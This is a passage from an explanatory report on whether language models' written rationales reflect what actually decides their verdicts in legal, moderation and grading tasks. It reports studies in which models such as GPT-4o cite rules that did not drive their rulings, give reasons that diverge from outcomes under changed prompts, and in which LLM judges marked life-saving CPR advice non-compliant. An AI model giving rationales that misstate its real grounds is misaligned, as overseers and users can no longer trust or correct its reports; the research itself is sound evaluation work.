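In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) ran the war crimes appeal 100 times with GPT-4o, 25 times for each combination of precedent and defendant. The precedent significantly affected GPT-4o's rulings, but the defendant's character did not. Spamann and Klöhn found the same pattern in 91 law students when they repeated their experiment in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

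| Share of written reasons that mention | GPT-4o | Judges | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| The precedent | 99% | 61% | 63% |
| The statute | 76% | 34% | 46% |
| Policy | 0% | 16% | 63% |
| Sympathy for the defendant | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The precedent GPT-4o cited did influence its verdicts, but GPT-4o cited it far more often than it changed the outcome. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in 98% of runs when the precedent supported this and in about 76% when it pointed the other way, so in most runs it would probably have upheld the conviction with either precedent. Posner and Saran suspect a general bias towards upholding the lower court, but none of the rationales they quote mentions such a bias.

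GPT-4o's reasons diverged more clearly from its rulings when the researchers changed its instructions. When they told it to take sympathy into account, its rationales often mentioned the general's remorse but dismissed it as irrelevant. Under this prompt, the precedent no longer had a significant effect on the rulings, yet 89% of the rationales still referred to it. In another test, they told the model to decide as a legal realist, a judge who gives weight to moral and practical consequences. Its reasons became less legalistic, but it still upheld the conviction every time.

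They also asked GPT-4o to assess the trial court's decision as a legal scholar instead of a judge. With this prompt, the defendant's character did affect the answer. Oddly, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the remorseful general. None of its rationales mentioned sympathy. A platform that tests its model with one prompt and then uses another could easily miss an effect like this.

GPT-4o is an old model, and it read only summaries of the longest documents, which may have left out some details that made a defendant sympathetic. Posner and Saran also tried six other models. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic defendant, as the human judges had, but Gemini 3 Pro did not.

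Their second study, *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026), used a more ordinary case from *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought* (Klerman and Spamann, 2022). A woman severely injured in a car crash was entitled to $750,000 for pain and similar harms under Nebraska law, but Kansas law capped the amount at $250,000. The judge had to decide which law applied. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts use a looser standard and apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both parties lived at the time.

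GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs, while 61 federal judges did so 52% of the time. GPT-4.1 got half its cases right. It followed South Dakota's standard 100% of the time and Wyoming's rule 0% of the time, as if it always chose the law of the parties' home state. An auditor who looked only at South Dakota cases would have found every verdict correct, because the problem appeared only when the rule changed.

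The judges applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%. This could be chance, but the South Dakota cases suggest it may not be. When Kansas law was correct, 17 of 23 judges got it wrong, and none of the 17 mentioned the cap. Nine of them wrote that the parties lived in different states, overlooking that only their homes at the time of the accident counted. When Nebraska law was correct, five of 25 judges made the same mistake. An innocent mistake should be about equally common in both situations, but this one was about twice as common (39% against 20%) when it helped the injured woman. The difference is weak evidence, though, because there were so few judges.

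GPT-4o made the same mistake about equally often in its wrong rulings, but those rulings referred to the money more openly. Seven of its 21 wrong rulings in the Kansas condition mentioned Nebraska's lack of a cap. The judges referred to the cap most clearly under Wyoming's strict rule, which two of them avoided by invoking a public policy exception. Judges may have to give their real reason for departing from a strict rule but can leave it out under a loose standard. Posner and Saran add that South Dakota's standard may permit some of the rulings they counted as errors, since it allows a court to consider several connections to each state.

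### Justifying a verdict without explaining it

For some purposes, this distinction may not matter. The legal philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued in 1961 that reaching a decision and justifying it are separate activities. On this view, a judge may start from a hunch or sympathy, and the opinion is still sound if its reasons hold up. By the same standard, a rationale that passes the checks for existence, support, applicability and entailment justifies its verdict, however the model reached it. The user who published the neighbour's address learns which rule the post broke and can dispute it.

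One practical argument for this view is that anyone can compare written reasons with the policy, whereas nobody can inspect a judge's mind, and methods for reading a model's activations are still crude. Having to write reasons may also constrain the decision. *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving* (Katz and Zamir, 2025) notes that legal systems expect writing to make judges deliberate more and follow the law more strictly. A judge who can't find valid reasons for a preferred outcome may have to give it up. A platform could impose a similar constraint by discarding any verdict whose rationale fails the checks.

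This restraint is weakest when valid reasons exist for both outcomes, as they did in the war crimes appeal. A sound opinion then shows that the verdict was permissible, but something other than the cited reasons may have decided it. Suppose a moderation model treats a neighbour's remarks like "everyone knows where I live" as consent when the neighbour has been rude online, and as a figure of speech when the neighbour is elderly and polite. Each rationale would be defensible by itself, so somebody would have to compare the cases to see the unfairness.

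People also use reasons to predict the next verdict, which is a problem for this view. Lawyers read judicial opinions to advise their clients, and users read a platform's explanations to learn what they may post. A user who reads that a casual remark doesn't count as consent will expect the same answer next time. If the verdict actually depended on the neighbour's manners, that prediction will fail, however good the model's argument was in the first case.

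A tester can measure how much rationales help readers predict a model's verdicts. One group of readers sees a case, the model's verdict and its rationale, then predicts the verdict on a slightly altered case. A second group makes the same prediction without seeing the rationale. If the first group is right 80% of the time and the second 60%, the rationales have improved accuracy by 20 percentage points. An unfaithful rationale can pass this test. A model might reach its verdict from surface cues and then cite the clause that usually accompanies them, so readers would still predict most verdicts correctly.

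Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights the words it supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon learn when to trust the system and do better with its explanations than without them, even though every explanation is false. The explanations are good enough for someone who only wants to know which answers to accept, but they would mislead a developer who tried to correct the system by studying the highlighted words.

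Training a model to imitate human judges could make the problem permanent. Posner and Saran observe that a perfect imitation would decide cases partly on non-legal grounds and write opinions that mention only the law. They find it hard to imagine a democracy accepting such a judge.

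## Why two models can agree on a verdict for different reasons

Suppose models A and B both return "violates" for the neighbour's post. Model A cites only clause 4.1, which the post breaks by publishing a home address without consent, and model B cites only clause 7.3, which the post also breaks by urging people to go there. If the neighbour had consented to publication, model A would return "allowed" and model B would still return "violates". Model B would be right, because consent to publication makes no difference under clause 7.3.

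### When the difference matters

If each model applies only the clause it cites, two facts determine their verdicts:

| | Urges people to confront someone at home | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a home address without consent | Both return "violates" | A returns "violates", B returns "allowed" |
| Gives no home address, or the resident consented | A returns "allowed", B returns "violates" | Both return "allowed" |

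The models agree on posts that break both clauses or neither, and disagree on the rest. Suppose 90 of 100 posts break neither clause, six break both, three break only clause 4.1, and one breaks only clause 7.3. The models then agree on 96 posts, with a kappa of 0.73, even though they apply different rules. They disagree on four of the ten posts that break the policy. If users start publishing more addresses without urging anyone to visit, agreement will fall although neither model has changed.

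The difference is often harmless for a single verdict, since either clause justifies removing the neighbour's post. It matters when someone uses past agreement to predict future agreement. For example, a platform might replace model A with a cheaper model B because they agreed on 96% of posts.

### Why the grounds differ

At least five causes can lead two models to the same verdict for different reasons, and a tester can often tell these causes apart by changing the case or the policy.

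| Cause | Example | A test that reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Overdetermination | The post breaks two clauses, and each model relies on a different one. | Add consent. Only A's verdict changes. |
| Habits of citation | Both models apply both clauses, but each cites only one. | Add consent. Both still return "violates", and A now cites clause 7.3. |
| Different readings of one clause | Both cite clause 4.1, but only B thinks "home" includes a holiday cottage. | Try a post that gives a cottage's address and nothing else. Only B returns "violates". |
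| Different surface cues | A reacts to the street number and B to "go there". | Try harmless posts that contain one cue each. A and B flag different posts. |
| A shared guess | Both assume that any platform would ban the post, then look for a clause. | Delete clauses 4.1 and 7.3. Both still return "violates". |

*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* gives real examples of models reading the same rules differently. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 graded 5,000 responses against OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec. Each pair of graders agreed on 68–77% of responses, and kappa for all three was 0.42. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change, and the model being graded wrote one. o3 passed the response because it contained no scientific falsehoods, but Claude failed it because leaving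 out two well-established theories conflicts with the rules on factual accuracy.

Claude was the strictest grader overall, flagging 48% of responses, while each of the others flagged about 36%. But it was the lenient one in a case about a bank's lending formula, where o3 required a disclaimer about financial advice, so making Claude less strict would not remove the disagreement. The requests were designed to make values conflict, and the graders would probably agree more often on ordinary ones. In those cases, matching verdicts could hide the same differences in interpretation.

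Judges can also share a reading that defeats a rule's purpose. One of OpenAI's rules tells models to help prevent imminent harm, but to give only generic advice and a disclaimer. In *SpecEval*, LLM judges marked several models' responses as non-compliant because the responses explained how to perform CPR, which could save a life. The judges had followed the rule's wording closely, so adding more judges that read rules this literally would only make the verdict look more certain.

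Some models may cite the same few familiar clauses in every case. When Majumdar and colleagues asked two models to justify their verdicts on posts that Bluesky had moderated, about 40% of the policy's 177 rules were never cited by either model. Many of those rules may have been irrelevant to the posts, so this is only weak evidence of habit. People also have habits of explanation. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) sorted annotators' explanations of whether one sentence implies another, and found that individuals favoured particular kinds of reasoning.

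A shared guess is harder to establish. One moderation system in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* often detected that a post broke some rule without selecting the right one, so two such systems could easily agree on "violates" and cite different rules. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations alone don't establish shared guesses, because even three perfect forecasters would have correlated errors. If all three correctly give an event a 30% chance and it happens, all three are off by 70 points in the same direction.

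*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one expected. Suppose two models each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models get them all right, while on the hard half each is right 60% of the time, independently. Each model's accuracy is still 80%, but they now agree on 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.36 + 0.16) = 76%. The extra eight percentage points come from the mix of easy and hard questions, since the models' errors on the hard ones are still independent.

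### Measuring overlap in the grounds

The simplest way to compare the clauses that two models cite for the same case is Jaccard overlap, which is the number of clauses in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If A cites clauses 4.1 and 7.3 and B cites 6.1 and 7.3, they share one clause out of three, so the overlap is 0.33. For the original models A and B, which each cite one clause and not the same one, it is 0.

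Jaccard overlap penalises differences in how many clauses each model cites. If model A cites clause 4.1 and model B cites clauses 4.1 and 7.3, the overlap is only 0.5, even though B also cites A's clause. A model that always cites one clause can never score above 0.5 against a model that always cites two.

Another approach is to compare how often each model cites each clause across all cases. Suppose clauses 4.1, 7.3 and 6.1 make up 70%, 20% and 10% of model A's citations, and 40%, 50% and 10% of model B's. The differences are 30, 30 and 0 percentage points, an average of 20. This comparison can miss complete disagreement. If A cites 4.1 on one post and 7.3 on the next, while B does the reverse, their shares are identical but their Jaccard overlap is 0 on both posts.

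Majumdar and colleagues used measures of this second kind on Bluesky's policy, comparing how often two models cited each rule. The rank correlation was 0.82 for posts the models labeled the same and 0.58 for posts they labeled differently. A correlation of 1 would mean both models had the same order of rules from most to least cited. This is some evidence that models applying a real policy usually have similar grounds when they agree, but it doesn't show that they cited the same rule for the same post.

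Part of that fall is automatic, because a model that labels a post "porn" will naturally cite the rule on porn. The disputes over rudeness are more informative. One model called a post rude and cited the definition of rudeness, while the other called it safe and cited the exceptions. Two of the researchers reviewed such cases separately. They agreed in 60% of cases on which model had the better policy support, but in only 40% on which had made the better decision.

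Both measures treat citing the same text as having the same reason. *LiTEx* (2025) found that people who highlight the same words can explain their answers differently, and that people with similar explanations can highlight different words. Two models that cite clause 4.1 could likewise disagree about what it means.

Comparing free-text rationales avoids this problem but requires sorting them into categories first. In *Fair Like Us?* (2026), three models divided resources between people and explained their choices, and LLM judges labelled the idea of fairness behind each explanation. All three models had the same most common idea in 21 of 25 conditions according to one judge, but in 15 according to another. The second judge sometimes labelled the idea of fairness that fit the division instead of the one the explanation described. A judge that infers the reason from the verdict can't be used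 to find out whether matching verdicts have different reasons.

### Moral verdicts and moral principles

Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether matching verdicts can rest on different reasons, in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*. They selected 500 short moral cases, and three people from a pool of five judged each one. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority human verdict on 88–89% of cases, and four smaller open models matched it on 79–86%.

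The humans and models also chose reasons from fixed lists for three kinds of case. If they judged an everyday action wrong, they chose one or more of ten principles, such as avoiding harm, telling the truth or keeping promises. For an excuse, they classified what was good or bad about it and could add principles from the same list. For a claim to deserve something, they chose one reason, such as "deserved". The first two rows of the table give Jaccard overlap, and the last two give the share of pairs that chose the same option.

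| Reasons compared | Two humans | A human and a model | Two leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles for everyday actions | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles for excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is good or bad about an excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason for a claim to deserve something | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

Two humans overlap at only 0.42, so the human–model overlap of 0.35 is not as low as it seems beside 88% agreement on verdicts. Most of the gap to a perfect score would remain even if models matched people as closely as people match each other. An action can be harmful, disrespectful and dishonest at once, so annotators could reasonably stress different aspects of it. The human–model figures also include the smaller models, which may have lowered them.

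On everyday actions, two leading models overlap with each other at 0.69, far above either figure involving humans. So even when three models cite the same principle, their agreement may be weak evidence of which principle people would cite.

Machidon and colleagues found the clearest difference between humans and models in the excuses. In one, someone who should pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All the humans and models rejected it, but two of the three humans marked it as irrelevant to the toll, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Overall, humans most often chose "irrelevant" (38%), and the leading models most often chose "morally wrong" (57%).

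If the models rejected the excuse only because theft is wrong, they should accept "No because I borrowed this car", which is equally irrelevant but not immoral. Machidon and colleagues didn't test variations like this, but another of their cases suggests that the models would reject it anyway. Several models also marked having walked the dog yesterday as a morally wrong excuse for refusing to walk it today. They may be using "morally wrong" as a label for any bad excuse. If so, the difference is one of vocabulary and would not predict different verdicts.

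Agreement on verdicts did not reliably predict agreement on reasons. Claude and Gemini matched the human majority almost equally often, but Gemini's choice of reasons differed substantially more from the humans' than Claude's did. The five annotators had broadly similar Central European backgrounds, so other people might have given different reasons.

### Agreeing that an answer is wrong but not why

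Graders can also appear to have different reasons because their instructions differ. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) studied wrong answers to mathematics problems in eleven languages. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer was wrong and, if so, whether the model that wrote it had noticed an important detail and then dropped or misused it. Native speakers judged 179 of the same answers.

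Claude and the native speakers agreed almost perfectly on which answers were wrong (kappa 0.93) but hardly at all on whether this kind of mistake was the reason (0.09). A second group of native speakers agreed fairly well with the first on the reason (0.66), which suggests that the category is clear enough to use. Most of Claude's disagreement came from its prompt. When Beesetty gave Claude the exact instructions that the humans had received, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.15 to 0.64 on the same answers.

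The human figure of 0.66 leaves out 21 answers that the second group called unclear. Counting those as examples of the mistake lowers the figure to 0.47, still well above Claude's original score. Both groups also saw the same worked example, which may have led them to the same narrow reading.

Beesetty also found that half of the wrong answers fitted more than one category of mistake. The program recorded only the first category that matched, so the share of failures in the "noticed and dropped" category ranged from 26% to 76% depending on the order of the checks.

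The same could happen with policy citations. If two models each cite only the first broken clause they find, one that reads the policy from the top would cite 4.1 for the neighbour's post, and one that starts from the bottom would cite 7.3. Their Jaccard overlap would be 0 even if they applied every clause the same way. Asking each model to rule on every clause avoids this.

### Finding the cases that separate two readings

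A tester who knows the rule each model follows can work out where they will split. Model A's rule is "a home address without consent", and model B's is "a call to confront someone at home". They disagree in exactly three situations:

- The post gives a home address without consent and contains no call to confront.
- The post contains a call to confront and gives no home address.
- The post contains a call to confront, and the resident consented to publication.

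Real laws have too many conditions to do this by hand, so Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, automated the process:

1. Nine models each turned ten provisions of EU law into decision trees, which combine yes-or-no conditions using "and", "or" and their negations.
2. Another model run matched the conditions that mean the same thing in different trees.
3. A logic solver listed every combination of facts on which two trees reach different outcomes.
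4. A model rewrote selected combinations as short stories for a lawyer to judge.

Of the 304 pairs of trees with enough matching conditions to compare, about half always reached the same verdict. The share of conditions that two trees had in common hardly predicted how many disagreements they had (rank correlation 0.09). Two trees can therefore reach the same verdict using different conditions. They can also disagree when their conditions are similar, because replacing a single "or" with "and" can change the verdict.

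One disagreement concerned Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans some systems that infer people's race from their bodies. The article has an exception that mentions law enforcement, which four trees applied to any use by the police and four others applied only if the data had also been lawfully acquired. Legal commentators also dispute this wording. Both groups of trees would presumably ban a shop from sorting its customers by race, so testing them on shops would not show that they disagree about the police.

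Comparing two trees can't reveal errors that they share. For a provision on unfair contract terms, two models made the same mistake about when a term counts as individually negotiated, so the comparison missed it. Vernie and Grabmair also used a model to match the conditions, and they could check whether its matches were consistent but not whether they were correct. In addition, a model may not follow its own tree when it judges a case directly.

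### Settling a case without settling the reasons

People in a legal dispute can agree on the result, and on a narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, argues that this is often good because it makes society more stable and lets people with different beliefs show each other respect. For example, two moderators might both apply clause 4.1 to the neighbour's post, although one thinks the clause protects privacy and the other thinks it prevents violence. They can decide the case without resolving that disagreement.

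This defence applies less well to models A and B. Sunstein's participants share a narrow explanation as well as a result, but A and B cite different clauses. Models also don't need to show each other respect. The practical advantage remains, since a platform can remove the post without first deciding what its privacy rules are ultimately for. But the platform shouldn't expect the agreement to last if a small change in the facts can end it.

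Graders can also accept the same principle but disagree about how it applies. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (Sunstein, 2007) describes people who agree on an abstract formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about much else. Similarly, both graders of the homeschool course accepted that responses should be factual, but they disagreed about whether leaving out evolution breaks that rule.

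### Counting verdicts or counting reasons

A platform that combines several models by majority vote has to decide what the models vote on. Courts with several judges face the same choice. *The Many as One* (Kornhauser and Sager, 2004) illustrates it with a claim for breach of contract, where the defendant is liable only if there was a contract and the defendant broke it.

| | Was there a contract? | Did the defendant break it? | Is the defendant liable? |
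|---|---|---|---|
| Judge X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge Y | No | Yes | No |
| Judge Z | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

In the doctrinal paradox, each judge reasons correctly from their own findings, but the verdict depends on how the court counts their votes. If it counts votes on the outcome, the defendant wins by two to one. If it counts votes on each issue and then applies the law, the defendant loses, because a majority found a contract and a majority found a breach.

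Under clause 4.1, the majority verdict can conflict with the majority findings on the clause's conditions. Suppose one model finds that a post gives a home address without consent, which is a breach. A second agrees that it is a home address but finds that the neighbour consented. A third finds no consent but takes the address to be a workplace. The verdict is "allowed" by two to one, yet two of the three models find that the address is a home and two find that there was no consent, so voting on each condition would give a breach. *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues* (2010) notes that the two methods can differ in only one direction when a rule requires every condition. If most models find all the conditions met, each condition must also have a majority, so voting on the conditions never finds fewer breaches of clause 4.1 than voting on the verdict.

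The direction reverses when any one of several clauses is enough. Suppose a user posts the address of a neighbour's hair salon, with a link to a petition and the words "tell her what you think". Three models consider every clause:

| | Clause 4.1 (home address) | Clause 6.1 (spam) | Clause 7.3 (confrontation) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | Broken | Not broken | Not broken | Violates |
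| Model 2 | Not broken | Broken | Not broken | Violates |
| Model 3 | Not broken | Not broken | Broken | Violates |
| Majority | Not broken | Not broken | Not broken | Violates |

The models are unanimous that the post violates the policy, yet two of the three reject each ground. To see what the unanimous verdict is worth, suppose that each model judges each clause correctly 90% of the time and that all errors are independent. Suppose also that, before the vote, each clause was equally likely to be broken or not, independently of the others. The probability that a particular one of the three models says "broken" and the other two say "not broken" is:

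- 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 if the post breaks the clause;
- 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 if it doesn't.

Each clause therefore has a 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.081) = 10% chance of being broken. The post has a 1 − 0.9³ = 27% chance of breaking at least one of them, so the unanimous verdict is probably wrong. If all three models had instead found a breach of clause 4.1, the post would have a 99.9% chance of breaking it.

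This calculation applies only because each model considered and rejected the other two clauses. If each model had cited one clause without mentioning the others, as A and B did with the original post, all three grounds might be valid. Someone who counts only the verdicts can't tell these two cases apart.

Assuming that errors are independent is also generous. Adding voters makes a majority vote more reliable if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, but *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that language models often converge on the same wrong answer. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the average correlation between the errors of two copies of the same model was 0.68. Ten such forecasters are equivalent to about 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 1.4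 independent ones. The correlation could be different when models judge policies.

Letting the models discuss a case first can make a vote look stronger than it is. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026) had LLM judges assess 280 candidate solutions. One round of debate raised the share of unanimous verdicts from 43% to about 94%. But when the judges took a second look without seeing each other's verdicts or reasons, the share still rose to 84%. Most of the new agreement therefore didn't require one judge to persuade another. To see where its models differ, a platform should record their verdicts and grounds before any second look.

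The result also depends on how many graders must object before a response counts as breaking the rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* measured how often all five of the OpenAI models it tested broke OpenAI's rules on the same request. Among the requests that divided those models most, the rate was 9.7% when a majority of graders had to object to each response and 49.4% when one objection was enough.

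Levmore observes in *Ruling Majorities and Reasoning Pluralities* that courts often require a majority for the outcome but not for the reasoning. In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) argue that neither way of counting is always better. They suggest that judges who face the paradox should vote on which method to use, after discussing questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons matter more.

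A platform could decide in advance, for each kind of case, whether its models must agree on the grounds as well as the verdict. If a post might put someone in immediate danger, the platform could hide it whenever most models return "violates", whatever their grounds, and send it to a person for review. For a permanent removal, it could require a majority on at least one clause. The Digital Services Act requires the platform to tell the user which of its terms the post broke, and in the salon case it could not name a clause that most of its models accept.

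## Whether requiring or rewarding good citations works

Besides measuring its models with these checks, a platform can withhold any verdict that fails one, train a model on rationales that pass, or reward a model during training for citations that pass. Each approach might make verdicts more accurate, improve the citations, or make the verdicts depend more on the cited rules, but success at one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a model could learn to quote clause 4.1 perfectly and still flag the neighbour's post because of the words "go there".

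### Withholding verdicts that fail a check

The fact-checking system in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* withholds verdicts automatically. A language model reads a claim and up to eight passages, then fills in a form with its verdict, whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, its confidence in each of those labels, and how much of the claim the passages cover. A program then applies four rules:

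- **Matching evidence:** this is the rule described earlier, under which "supported" or "refuted" needs a passage that the model labelled the same way.
- **Coverage:** "supported" needs the model to report that the passages cover what the claim asserts.
- **Conflict:** if the passages point in opposite directions, the verdict must be "conflicting evidence", and that verdict needs passages on both sides.
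- **Attribution:** if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks that the cited passages establish who said what, and when.

If a verdict breaks a rule, the program changes it to "not enough information". The table shows the results for a 9-billion-parameter model that judged 293 claims.

| Rule | Verdicts withheld | Had been right | Had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
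| Matching evidence | 9 | 3 | 6 |
| Coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 24 | 10 | 14 |

The verdicts that the rules withheld were wrong 58% of the time, compared with about a quarter of the time for all verdicts. But the number of correct results still fell from 220 to 215, because "not enough information" was the right answer for only five of the 14 wrong verdicts withheld. The largest drop was on AVeriTeC's real-world claims, where correct results fell from 71 to 65 out of 100.

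Without the rules, 14 of these 24 claims would have had wrong verdicts. With them, 19 wrongly end as "not enough information". The rules are therefore worth having if a wrong verdict is more than 19/14, or about 1.4, times as bad as an unnecessary refusal to decide. Without the attribution rule, the comparison is 11 wrong verdicts against 10 unnecessary refusals, so the other three rules are worth having even if the two errors are equally bad.

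The attribution rule did badly partly because a list of words triggers it. For example, it examined the claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states" because the program mistook the noun "states" for a verb. A better trigger would avoid such mistakes.

The matching rule sometimes detects an error but discards the information needed to fix it. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a passage saying that the holiday honours them, labelled it as refuting the claim, reasoned that the claim was false, and then entered "supported". The program changed this to "not enough information", although the model's own labels pointed to the correct answer. Taking the verdict from the passage labels would have been right in all five cases like this, and in 19 of 27 cases across ten other runs with different judges. Asking the model to resolve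 the contradiction may therefore be better than withholding the verdict.

Those ten judges received identical evidence under the first three rules, and the effect ranged from a gain of four correct results to a loss of 15. The judge that lost 15 often returned "supported" while reporting low coverage. A platform that changes its model should therefore measure the effect of its rules again.

The rules also did worse when the system had to search full collections of sources instead of small sets of relevant passages. The rules withheld 37 verdicts, 20 of which (54%) were right. About 56% of all verdicts had been right before the rules were applied (calculated from the published scores), so withholding verdicts at random would have done about as well. The researchers had also used all 293 claims while developing the system, so results on new claims could differ.

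None of the rules tests whether the model based its verdict on the evidence. A model that recognises a claim from its training can pass by returning "supported" and then labelling a suitable passage to match.

### Requiring an exact quotation

Models usually provide citations when asked. In *Prompt Framing and Evidence Requirement for AI-Generated Educational Responses in Dental Education*, 19 of 20 answers included citations when the prompt required peer-reviewed sources, compared with 5 of 20 when it didn't. The study did not check whether the sources were real.

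Windisch, Weyrich and colleagues (2026), in *Show Your Work*, set a stricter requirement. Three models read the abstracts of 200 cancer trials and decided whether each trial accepted patients with localised disease, metastatic disease (cancer that has spread), both or neither, or answered "unclear". In one condition they gave only the verdict. In the other they also had to copy a supporting quotation from the abstract, and a program checked whether it appeared there. Each model judged every abstract three times in each condition. Arrows in the table show the change when the quotation was required.

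| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable verdicts | 86.2% → 84.3% | 98.3% → 92.8% | 96.0% → 94.5% |
| Accuracy, majority of three runs | 78.5% → 77.5% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 78.5% → 72.5% |
| Agreement between runs (kappa) | 0.969 → 0.967 | 0.891 → 0.829 | 0.905 → 0.928 |
| Runs with an exact quotation | 83.3% | 91.2% | 91.2% |
| Predictions whose quotation LLM judges accepted | 74–79% | 48–59% | 67–74% |

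No model became more accurate, and Claude's accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount. The clause-quoting prompt described earlier also failed to improve accuracy. The page-grounded prompt for checking legal citations caught more errors, but it also rejected more valid citations.

In the last two rows, nearly all the quotations were exact, but the judges often found that they didn't justify the verdict, so finding a quotation in the source is not enough. Some of these failures may come from the requirement, because the program accepted only one continuous passage. If an abstract mentions localised disease in one sentence and metastatic disease in another, no short quotation proves "both". The neighbour's post has the same problem, since quoting clause 4.1 can't show that the neighbour refused consent.

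The quotations were more useful for deciding which verdicts to trust. Windisch and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of a model's positive answers that are right) and recall (the share of true positives it finds), here averaged over the four possible answers. When Claude was required to give a quotation, its F1 was 0.777 across all the cases it answered. On the cases where a judge accepted its quotation, F1 was between 0.856 and 0.917, depending on the judge. Keeping only those cases meant setting aside at least a quarter of Claude's predictions, which makes sense only if a person can review them.

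The reference answers came from full articles, while the models saw only abstracts. Some of the models' refusals and supposed errors were therefore reasonable given the abstracts alone.

### Training on filtered rationales

Withholding leaves the model itself unchanged. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *ConsisGuard*, tried to train a guard model whose verdicts follow from its rationales. Their method starts with four steps:

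1. A larger "teacher" model, DeepSeek-R1, receives a safety policy, a text and the correct verdict, and writes a rationale.
2. An LLM judge scores the rationale for policy grounding, meaning whether it applies the policy correctly to the text, and for decision entailment, meaning whether the verdict follows from it.
3. A program averages the two scores and discards rationales below a threshold.
4. A smaller model learns to produce the remaining rationales and verdicts.

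The score for the third step is

consistency = λ × grounding + (1 − λ) × entailment

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. An average can hide a serious fault. With λ = 0.5, a rationale that scores 10 for grounding and 4 for entailment gets 7, the same as one that scores 7 on both. On the judge's scale, an entailment score of 4 means that the rationale partly contradicts the verdict. Setting a minimum for each score would exclude such cases.

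A further stage of training works on the model's activations. Wang and colleagues identify the components that matter most when the model writes a rationale and those that matter most when it gives a verdict. They record the typical activity of both groups in examples with high consistency scores, and the difference between the two. They then penalise the model during training for moving away from these patterns, aiming to keep the process that writes the reasons connected to the process that decides.

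The table gives F1 for detecting harmful content, on a scale from 0 to 100. GuardReasoner is an earlier guard model that also writes rationales.

| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 69.94 | 68.05 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 80.82 | 81.22 |
| ConsisGuard-7B, without the activation stage | 81.10 | 80.78 |
| ConsisGuard-7B | 81.58 | 81.65 |

ConsisGuard's lead over GuardReasoner is less than one point on both tasks, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the two are probably about equally good at reaching the right verdict. The filter does seem to help, since F1 on prompts fell by 1.7 points when policy grounding was dropped from the filter and by 0.7 when decision entailment was dropped.

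The clearer benefit is consistency. Guard models sometimes describe a harm and then return "safe", or find nothing wrong and return "unsafe". Both kinds of contradiction became rarer with filtered training, and rarer still with the activation stage. However, an LLM judge used the same criteria to choose the training rationales and score the results, so part of the improvement may be that the model learned to produce what this judge scores highly. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may reflect the judge's biases and call for more human validation.

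The teacher's rationales are also post-hoc justifications, because the teacher is given the correct verdict before it writes. If a dataset wrongly labels the bakery's post as a violation, the teacher has to justify that label, and a persuasive rationale could pass the filter. The trained model's own rationales need not be post-hoc, since it writes them before its verdict and without being given the answer, so the verdict may depend on them. But imitation alone can't ensure this, because a model can copy the style of an argument while deciding from surface cues.

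A platform could instead have the teacher judge each case without seeing the answer and keep only the rationales that reach the correct verdict. Those rationales would be closer to real reasoning, but the training set would lose the cases the teacher gets wrong, and some of the remaining rationales would reach the correct verdict by luck.

ConsisGuard's experiments also use a single safety policy. They can't show whether its verdicts would change if someone changed the policy.

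### Rewarding citations directly

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The search agents in the planting tests had been rewarded mainly for correct final answers, which did not make their citations measurably more faithful. Other researchers reward the citations as well. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) traces this idea to at least 2022, when a system used a separate model to judge whether each quotation supported the claim beside it.

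*DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to write research reports, uses the formula

citation reward = 0.6 × support + 0.4 × existence

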